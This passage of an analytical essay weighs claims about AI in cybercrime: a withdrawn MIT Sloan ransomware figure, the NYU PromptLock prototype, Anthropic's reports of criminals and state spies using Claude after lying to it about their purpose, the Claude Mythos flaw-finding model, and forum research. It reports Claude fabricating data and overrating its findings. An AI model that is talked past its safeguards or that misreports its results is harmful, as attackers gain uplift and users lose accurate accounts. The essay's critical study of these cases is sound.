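The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he complained that the paper wrongly described nearly every major gang as using AI and gave no evidence. He also mocked it for crediting Emotet, a defunct piece of malware, with "AI-like features". Marcus Hutchins, who found the switch that stopped WannaCry in 2017, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methods.

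Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes Beaumont's argument that firms responding to attacks keep finding the same ways in, chiefly stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This is good evidence against the idea that AI had transformed ransomware, but weaker evidence about whether criminals use AI at all, because responders can see how an intruder got in but often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the intruder's code. Beaumont went too far when he added that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", since Anthropic had already described a criminal selling ransomware written with its model Claude.

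MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the team was working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that people should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. The second and third points are reasonable. The first may well be true, but the paper's method couldn't show it, and the 2023 column suggests that it didn't. The blog post became *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), whose editor's note still described the working paper as "being updated" in May 2026.

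Techzine reports that critics also suspected a conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper gives some support to that suspicion, since it recommends automated assessment of cyber risk and cites, in a footnote, a Safe Security blog post about how the company was transforming cyber risk management. The number was wrong because of the labels, regardless of who funded the work, but the university's name made the company's claim look independent. A reviewer with no tie to either would probably have caught the problem quickly.

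The paper's practical advice was better than its statistic. It first recommended automating basic security, on the grounds that many attacks exploit unpatched software and stolen passwords, a point Beaumont also made. A company that believed the headline would have spent its money fairly well if it followed only that recommendation, but perhaps not if it bought protection specifically against AI-driven ransomware.

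Pixel Envy noticed that the same TechRadar writer had covered both the claim and its collapse. The second article mentioned that "several outlets" had cited the figure but not that TechRadar was one of them, and the first article had no correction.

### PromptLock

Another ransomware scare came two weeks before the 80 per cent figure made the news. On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware". Its researchers had found the program on the file-scanning service VirusTotal and named it PromptLock. The program used an open language model from OpenAI to write its code and make many of its decisions.

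ESET wrote that it hadn't seen PromptLock in any actual attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the program's payment address led to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and a real criminal would be unlikely to have ransoms sent there. But ESET also put out a press release calling the threat "very real", and the headlines followed its tone. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* offered to explain "why we should all be worried". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* said that hackers had finally found a practical use for AI models that run on an ordinary computer.

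The supposed hackers were a research team at New York University. They had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final tests without marking it as academic work. ESET added an update on 3 September, and Infosecurity Magazine added one on 5 September. ESET stood by the phrase "first known", which is defensible if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware.

Some accounts exaggerate ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET mistook the files for working ransomware built by criminals. ESET's original announcement was more careful, as were its remarks at the time to the reporter who wrote CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

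The prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to carry out the main stages of an attack in laboratory conditions, with no person directing it. According to iTnews, models correctly flagged between 63 and 96 per cent of sensitive files, depending on the type of computer, and a complete run cost about $0.70 at commercial prices. Raz and colleagues argue that such savings could make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously too poor to target, which repeats the 2018 argument about labour costs but adds a measured price.

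The $0.70 covers only part of a ransomware attack. The experiment began with the program already running on the victim's computer. Raz and colleagues left out how it would get there, how it would spread or evade security software, and how anyone would negotiate and collect a ransom. Criminals put much of their effort into those stages. The prototype was therefore evidence of a limited capability, but not of adoption or damage. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, recorded it as a hazard because it had caused no harm.

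Md Raz, the lead author, told iTnews that the confusion showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". That gives his prototype too much credit, since ESET had only the files and suspected a proof of concept anyway. He was more persuasive when he told CyberScoop that the coverage spread so widely because people presented the program as being "in the wild". He thought this was lucky because it got defenders talking about a new kind of threat. The team had at least considered the attention hazard, since it withheld much of its material in case attackers used it.

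The general warning about AI-powered attacks soon looked better founded than the PromptLock case that had prompted it. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* argued in September that criminals were already using AI for extortion. Later in the year, NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reported that Google's analysts had found attackers deploying malware that used language models while running.

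### The extortion campaign

Anthropic published its first detailed case of AI-run extortion on 27 August, the day after ESET's announcement. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Within about a month, the criminal had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare organisations, emergency services, government agencies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

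Claude helped the criminal get into networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. Jacob Klein, who led the investigating team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. But the criminal also contributed a good deal by giving Claude written instructions on his preferred methods, along with a false story about why he wanted the work done.

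Klein also said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. This claim about uplift is plausible, but Anthropic did not estimate how many organisations the same man could have extorted without Claude. The report's summary stresses that people with few technical skills can now carry out complex crimes. Klein, however, described "a sophisticated actor", which sounds more like a criminal who arrives with his methods written down, and if so, Claude probably increased his speed more than his skill.

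Outsiders had little to check. Anthropic named no victims, didn't say whether any had paid, labelled the report's sample documents "simulated", and shared the technical traces of the attack only with "key partners". News reports soon dropped the word "potentially". The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted at least 17 organizations", while Infosecurity Magazine wrote "over 17" and described the criminal as a group. These changes were much smaller than those made to the 80 per cent figure, perhaps because the report gave journalists specific details, which are harder to inflate than a percentage.

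Anthropic banned the accounts and began building software to detect this kind of activity. It said it was publishing the cases to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. The report also covers less dramatic misuse that may matter as much, such as North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. Anthropic's investigators thought these workers couldn't do basic technical tasks without Claude.

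Dunne, writing for the news site Mugglehead, reported the flawed MIT Sloan figure and then cited the real case in Anthropic's August report as further evidence of AI-powered crime. That case involved seventeen organisations, too few to support a claim about thousands of attacks, but presenting the two together must have made the claim look more solid.

### The espionage campaign

On 13 November Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page account of an operation it had detected in September. The company attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them.

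According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an Ars Technica article reprinted by technology24foryou, gives Anthropic's estimate that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Another reprint, on Creative Collaboration (2025), quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

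Within days, the announcement was repeated by Dave Smith (2025) at Fortune and many others, including the law firm Paul, Weiss. They all relied on Anthropic, so their agreement added no evidence.

Security researchers were much less impressed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and reports Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organisations could use to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

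Tentler's objection draws on long experience of models that refuse or fail, but it does little to undermine this report. The attackers had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and most of their targets seem to have kept them out. A group that tries to break into 30 organisations and succeeds with a few doesn't need a reliable model.

Beaumont's complaint is harder to answer. Publishing the traces might not have helped defenders much, since the group had mostly used common, freely available tools, but it would have helped people check the story. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. Those recipients could test at least part of the account. Everyone else had to trust a company that gains when people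 think its models are powerful, which is the suspicion behind the word "criti-hype".

That suspicion is fair, but the announcement also embarrassed Anthropic, because it admitted that spies had got past its safeguards and used its product against governments and banks. If the company had invented the story as an advertisement, it would more likely have said that the safeguards worked. There are also good reasons to keep victims' names and working methods private. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the operation happened roughly as described, but to be much less confident in the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

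Even if that figure is accurate, it is hard to know what it measures. Ordinary hacking programs have done most of the repetitive work for decades, and one that checks thousands of computers overnight could be credited with well over 90 per cent of the work. It would be more useful to know how many operations the same people could run with and without Claude. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operation used to take 100 hours of skilled work and a model now does 90 of them. The group can run ten operations in the time it once needed for one. If its members must also spend ten hours on each operation checking the model's false reports, they can run only five. Anthropic's admission about fabricated findings therefore matters for judging how dangerous the operation was, though most headlines left it out.

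### Questions for the next statistic

The paper that Siegel and colleagues withdrew contains another alarming figure, which got less attention: a claimed increase of over 1,000 per cent in AI-generated phishing emails since 2022. Four questions are enough to discredit it, and they work on most claims of this kind.

The footnote traces the figure to SlashNext, the company that made WormGPT famous. A reader who saw it in both a university paper and SlashNext's publicity would have seen the same company's count twice.

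The title of SlashNext's press release refers to a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. Siegel and colleagues misreported this as an increase in AI-generated phishing emails, which nobody can count reliably. The ransomware figure had a similar fault, since it was a count of gangs presented as a count of attacks.

Measuring the 1,265 per cent rise from ChatGPT's launch invites people to assume that ChatGPT caused it. It would help to know how fast phishing was growing before then. The amount of email the company scanned also matters. If it found 100 phishing emails in a million messages one year and 1,365 in 13.65 million the next, it could report the same rise even though phishing had become no more common.

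*Who profits?* SlashNext does, if its figure frightens people into buying protection. But a reader who relied on this question alone would have dismissed Anthropic's two cases along with the MIT Sloan paper, so it mainly helps readers decide how rigorously to ask the other three questions. It also helps them spot statements that a source had a reason to leave out. Anthropic reported that Claude made up some of its results, which makes both the product and the story less impressive, so this is probably among the safest claims in the report to believe.

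## The alarm over Claude Mythos, April to October 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

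Developers had already repaired the flaws used as examples in the announcement. One had let attackers crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. A hash doesn't reveal the description, but once the description is published, anyone can check that the two match. Outsiders therefore had to wait until after April to test the claim.

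Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Defenders had a long list of repairs to make in the extra time, whereas there had been little for them to do when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

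The episode is the best test so far of whether alarm speeds up defence, because Anthropic's formal warning has an exact date and only some defenders had access to the model, while the rest had just the news coverage.

### Central bankers and the "vulnpocalypse"

The first official reaction came the same day, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting.

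The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so news coverage of the announcement is very unlikely to have prompted it. Earlier coverage may have contributed, because Fortune had revealed the model and its cyber risks in late March, after a data leak at Anthropic. But Anthropic had also been talking to US officials before the announcement, so the officials didn't have to rely on the press. The public learned of the meeting two days later from unnamed sources, and the White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on Fox News, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic itself said that a wider release depended on better safeguards.

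The meeting itself then became news. On 10 April the Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders. The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a standing group on the financial sector's resilience, which includes the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said he had woken up, he thought on the previous Friday, to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

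That Friday was three days after the announcement but only one day after news of the Washington meeting. If Bailey remembered correctly, the news that reached London was as much about the American reaction as about Anthropic's claim. Kasperson and colleagues would probably call this amplification, since each official response gave the next institution a reason to think the danger was serious without adding any evidence about the model.

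On 20 April Deutsche Bank chief Christian Sewing, speaking for Germany's banks, said that Mythos was no reason for panic but belonged in "daily risk management". According to Bloomberg's *German banks aren’t panicking over Mythos AI threat, Sewing says* (2026), he supported restricting access for the time being, and his association set up a working group to advise smaller banks. Bankers have good reason to sound calm, since panic would worry their customers. But his position was also consistent, because he took the risk seriously enough to want the model kept from most people, including most banks. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, instead wanted all relevant institutions to have the technology so that none gained an unfair advantage, teiss reports.

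Security specialists talked about a "vulnpocalypse", a flood of newly discovered vulnerabilities that would arrive faster than anyone could fix them. Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* claims that, with enough computing power, the model finds a way into "essentially everything it is pointed at". A writer for the Cloud Security Alliance used the word more precisely, arguing that the danger lay in the time between a patch's release and its installation. The same writer compared the moment to the year 2000 bug, which also called for a coordinated national effort but had a fixed deadline. The word was still in headlines in November, after four major American systems failed within six days.

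On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. It passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to approved defenders. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

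A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) recalled that the company had initially considered the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase people had also used for GPT-2, though it was a fairer summary this time. As late as 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such a model. It may have finished building such safeguards in the following 18 days, or it may have decided that blocking a whole subject was good enough. Either way, the period when only chosen defenders had this kind of model was short.

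### What the outside testers found

The most useful early check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell products. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025.

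The second was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

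AISI's test network had no staff watching for intruders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. AISI also didn't penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is much narrower than "essentially everything it is pointed at", though many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

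AISI's result also probably understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but in a later test the version that Anthropic's partners received completed it in three of ten attempts.

The two versions caused some confusion. On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped clear it up with a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review split Anthropic's claim into two, because an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

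For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and plotted models' scores against their dates. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached the score the line predicted for about seven months later, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and even three months is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics thought was just as good, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

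The sceptics had a reason for thinking Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which did perform much like GPT-5.5. Others used tests that were too easy to reveal a difference, since both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests released later did show a difference.

### More flaws, or more looking?

Mythos Preview may also have been much better at finding flaws, but this is harder to establish. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations whose software the model had helped to check. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This does not prove that the model was better, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own programme.

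Suppose that in 2025 a company spent $100,000 a month using an older model to look for flaws, and found 100 a month. In May 2026 it uses the new model and finds 362, a rise of 262 per cent. How much of that rise came from the new model depends on how much the company spent that month. All the figures except the percentage are invented.

| Spending in May 2026 | Flaws found | Cost per flaw | Flaws per dollar, compared with 2025 |
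|---|---|---|---|
| $362,000 | 362 | $1,000 | The same |
| $181,000 | 362 | $500 | Twice as many |
| $100,000 | 362 | $276 | 3.6 times as many |

The published count is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which one happened. The first row slightly understates the new model's advantage, because the easiest flaws usually turn up first and the older model would probably have found fewer than 362 on the same larger budget. A proper test would give both models the same code and budget.

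The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model reported five flaws as confirmed, but only one was real, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find, and the result doesn't apply to software that nobody had checked.

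Mozilla's figures for its Firefox browser suggest that several factors increased the number of security flaws it fixed. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that Mozilla fixed about 25 flaws a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had new search tools and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 423 in April, when it also had Mythos Preview. Wiblin concluded that the tools and the model were both large factors. This seems right, but he had no figures for how much computing Mozilla used each month, so some of April's rise could be due to Mozilla using more of it.

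Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Mythos Preview probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This matters because a person has to read every report.

### Four readings of the announcement

Soon after the announcement, Gary Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that things were probably not as bad as Anthropic said. He is a frequent critic of AI companies. He cited the security expert Heidy Khlaaf and quoted a friend who suspected hype, because nobody outside could evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it. Marcus still praised Anthropic's restraint and thought the model might do serious harm. His main conclusion was that governments should decide what companies may release, since outsiders can't tell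 real fear from advertising.

AISI's evaluation partly separated them within weeks, which supports Marcus's call for government involvement but not his pessimism about telling them apart. He was right that Anthropic stood to gain. He admitted he was guessing, and his guess about exploits now looks too low.

Another sceptical argument was that few of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities Anthropic claimed to have found appeared in public records. In mid-April, a week after the announcement, the security company VulnCheck searched those records and found 40 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. But researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the developer can fix it, so the count should have been low at that point whether or not Anthropic's claim was true.

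In an explainer video a few days after the announcement, Wiblin called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that line and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50. He had reasoned that because the model found flaws in all the main browsers and operating systems, as the best government hackers do, it could also get into almost any ordinary device, as they can. But an attacker often has to link several flaws together to get in, and Anthropic hadn't shown that the model could do this for every system. iPhones, for example, are especially hard to break into remotely.

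He still thought the response should depend on what AI can do and how fast it is improving, not on how far one model is ahead of another. He pointed out that if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, that was worse news, because it meant the ability was spreading faster. This answers much of the sceptical case, because networks are no safer if Mythos was less special than advertised.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for urgent action: public money to find and fix flaws in open-source software, support for local governments' defences, and a version of Glasswing for the companies that make industrial equipment. Most of these proposals would be useful against any attacker, but the evidence behind them is mixed. IAPS repeats as fact Anthropic's figure that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 spying campaign. It also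 reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

Attackers have probably sped up, but the second figure may greatly overstate by how much. If each year's average covers the flaws disclosed that year, a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be exploited, while one from April 2026 has had a few days. The recent average then leaves out every flaw that attackers will exploit later, so it would be short even if they hadn't sped up at all.

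### Ten thousand flaws and 629 patches

In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many fixes as usual. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that had begun with a hacked email account and fake phone calls, an older kind of crime that gets few headlines.

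Partners mostly don't publish what they fix in their own products, so outsiders can track only Anthropic's search of open-source software over time. That software's code is public and often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
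|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding the flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of people to check, report and fix them, and says some maintainers asked it to slow down. The share patched will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but they would need to patch much faster to catch up.

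The trade press can evidently pick up a deflating statistic from a vendor as easily as an alarming one. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, gave an even gloomier figure of 217 fixes and called the results "a staggering failure". Two days later Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked it against Anthropic's own page and found that 217 was the number of entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while maintainers had released patches for 629. As a measure of repairs, VulnCheck's count was nearly three times too low.

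VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the flaws had been repaired before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of finding them first. Similarly, the small number of serious computer failures at the start of 2000 could have meant either that the Y2K threat was exaggerated or that the repairs had worked.

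Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17 per cent of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. In a later batch of 34 published reports to curl, the developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, judged six to be minor, and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tended to overrate its findings. In May, only 62 per cent of the flaws that it had called serious and that reviewers had examined were both real and serious.

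KIberblick runs its own small scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. The site has an interest in the comparison, and maintainers can handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,087. Still, a careful report is worth more than several hasty ones if the main limit is the number of people available to deal with them.

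Anthropic originally committed up to $100 million in credits for searching for vulnerabilities and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source maintainers. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they paid for its own product. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, nearly nine times the earlier donations, four and a half months after the search became public.

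### Those without the model

Simon Willison, an independent software developer who took the warning seriously, immediately noted that it was bad news for anyone who wasn't a trusted partner. Glasswing's partners included the makers of the most widely used software, so their repairs also protected billions of people who weren't partners. But someone still has to install each repair, and much of the world's software comes from companies that weren't partners.

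IAPS found no sign that the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, had joined. Their products run power grids and water plants. In a 2024 survey of organisations that use such equipment, only 15 per cent installed patches at least once a month, partly because they couldn't easily stop the machines. Hospitals have a similar problem. Releasing many new patches at once could put organisations like these in danger even if the patches are good, because attackers can learn from each patch what was wrong with the older version.

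Access widened fairly quickly. In early June Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who could show they qualified.

Everyone else had the warning and their managers' and regulators' responses to it. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports accounts of the change from people at several firms that advise companies on security. Kathryn Hall of Optiv said that boards were now listening, though progress varied a lot between organisations. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture said that about 80 per cent of the early conversations with clients were about patching faster. By October, about 80 per cent were about rethinking the whole approach,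 for example by working out which flaws an attacker could actually reach. Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security said that companies had already been moving towards continuous checks of this kind and had expected to do so gradually, but Mythos sped up the move.

These are impressions from people who sell the services, and none gave figures for how quickly clients now install patches. Brickhouse's account is the most believable of the three because Brickhouse claims the least. As with the 1984 computer crime law, the alarm seems to have sped up work already under way.

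On 15 May, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms that AI models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and listed steps to take, including fixing flaws faster and replacing unsupported systems. They added in a closing note that the statement wasn't meant to introduce new expectations. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Bailey had also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, and the company agreed.

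By July, Bailey was much more measured than in April. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he wrote that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that the best models were expensive and restricted, though he expected these limits to weaken (Bailey, 2026). He also warned that the repairs themselves could do damage, because banks that change their software faster and more often will make more mistakes and have more outages. The extra safety checks after the Three Mile Island accident had a similar drawback.

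Two weeks later Bailey was trying to calm an alarm he had helped to spread. The *Daily Mail* had claimed that the Bank's own defences were unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) called this "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" and said that, for security reasons, the Bank didn't discuss its defences in detail, so readers had no way to check either side's claims.

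### Headlines or access?

Media coverage did not cause some of the repairs. Partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and developers had already patched OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux by the time of the announcement. If Anthropic had shared the model with the same organisations without announcing it publicly, those organisations would presumably have found most of the same flaws. The credits were also part of the original plan, not a response to public worry.

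The bank chiefs didn't need access to the model to attend the meeting in Washington. The meeting also came too soon to be a response to headlines about the announcement. Coverage of the March leak may have helped to prompt it, as may Anthropic's private talks with officials, but the public accounts don't show which mattered more.

Evidence of the headlines' effect has to come from organisations that heard the warning but didn't have the model. According to Anthropic's May update, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Maintainers had by then patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a company can repair its own software without waiting for a volunteer, and Anthropic didn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. But it seems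 that many companies could already have been making such repairs and had lacked a reason to start.

Anthropic says that Glasswing spurred organisations to do this. It was also selling them a new scanning tool, which some would have bought without the alarm. Measuring the alarm's effect would require comparing how long companies outside the programme took to install patches before and after April, and accounting for the trend already under way. None of the public accounts of the six months includes those numbers.

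The sceptics' best argument is that older models could have found most of these flaws, as the curl result and Epoch AI's review suggest. If so, the flaws had stayed open because hardly anyone was paying to look for them, which makes the alarm look more useful. The extra money that companies chose to spend after 7 April makes it harder to measure how good Mythos was, but it is a large part of judging whether the warning helped. That spending led to a great many discoveries and, at least in open-source software, far fewer repairs.

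## What criminals did with AI in 2026

Much of the alarm over Mythos was about what criminals might do with such a model. The best evidence of what they were already doing with weaker models comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which has collected more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from the criminal underground. Hughes and colleagues, from the centre and two Scottish universities, searched this collection for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

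### Reading the forums

There were too many threads to study them all closely, so two researchers analysed 3,203, and one of them also read more than 20,000 others. They picked 300 of the 3,203 at random and another 300 from across the topics that software had identified. They found the remaining 2,603 with a language model running on their own computers. The model sorted every thread by whether someone in it used AI to write code, commented on the practice, or said that AI had changed how they worked or got them past an obstacle. It labelled 97.3 per cent of the threads "other".

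That figure doesn't measure the share of cybercriminals who ignored AI, because the model was used to find talk about coding. A fraudster who wrote love letters with ChatGPT therefore belonged under "other". The search words also included "model", which has many uses unrelated to AI.

The classifier was also unreliable. About 80 per cent of the threads it picked out concerned AI and coding, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The 106 threads it marked as showing someone get past an obstacle therefore can't be counted as 106 beginners who learned to hack. Hughes and colleagues dropped the labels and read all 2,603 threads as one batch. That batch was still misleading on its own, because it was mostly long discussions about programming. In the random samples, they found other, far more common uses of AI that the classifier had missed.

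### Who got anything out of it

In threads about dark AI tools such as WormGPT, people mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Those who had tried the tools tended to say they didn't produce usable code without a lot of expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that any beginner had used one to build something that worked.

Mainstream chatbots were more useful, but mainly to people who could already program, and often for their day jobs or hobbies. Users had to know enough to tell which part of the code was broken. Beginners gained little, partly because they had never needed to write much code. Ready-made attack scripts are cheap or free on the forums, so the barrier AI was supposed to lower was already low. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

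Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability. When one member posted an AI-assisted recipe for disguising malware, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could do their job in an hour a day.

AI caught on in trades that were already automated and earned very little per attempt. People in these trades used it to fill junk websites that earn advertising money, run fake social media accounts and write e-books for sale. One seller involved in romance fraud and fake sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice. He said that he showed doubtful customers a photograph with their name on it and, in a few cases, made a live deepfaked video call.

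AI was also hurting these trades. Google's AI summaries drew readers away from the junk websites. Romance fraudsters complained that some lonely people were turning to chatbots instead and the rest had grown suspicious. Some members thought that a real woman who answered her own messages could now charge more.

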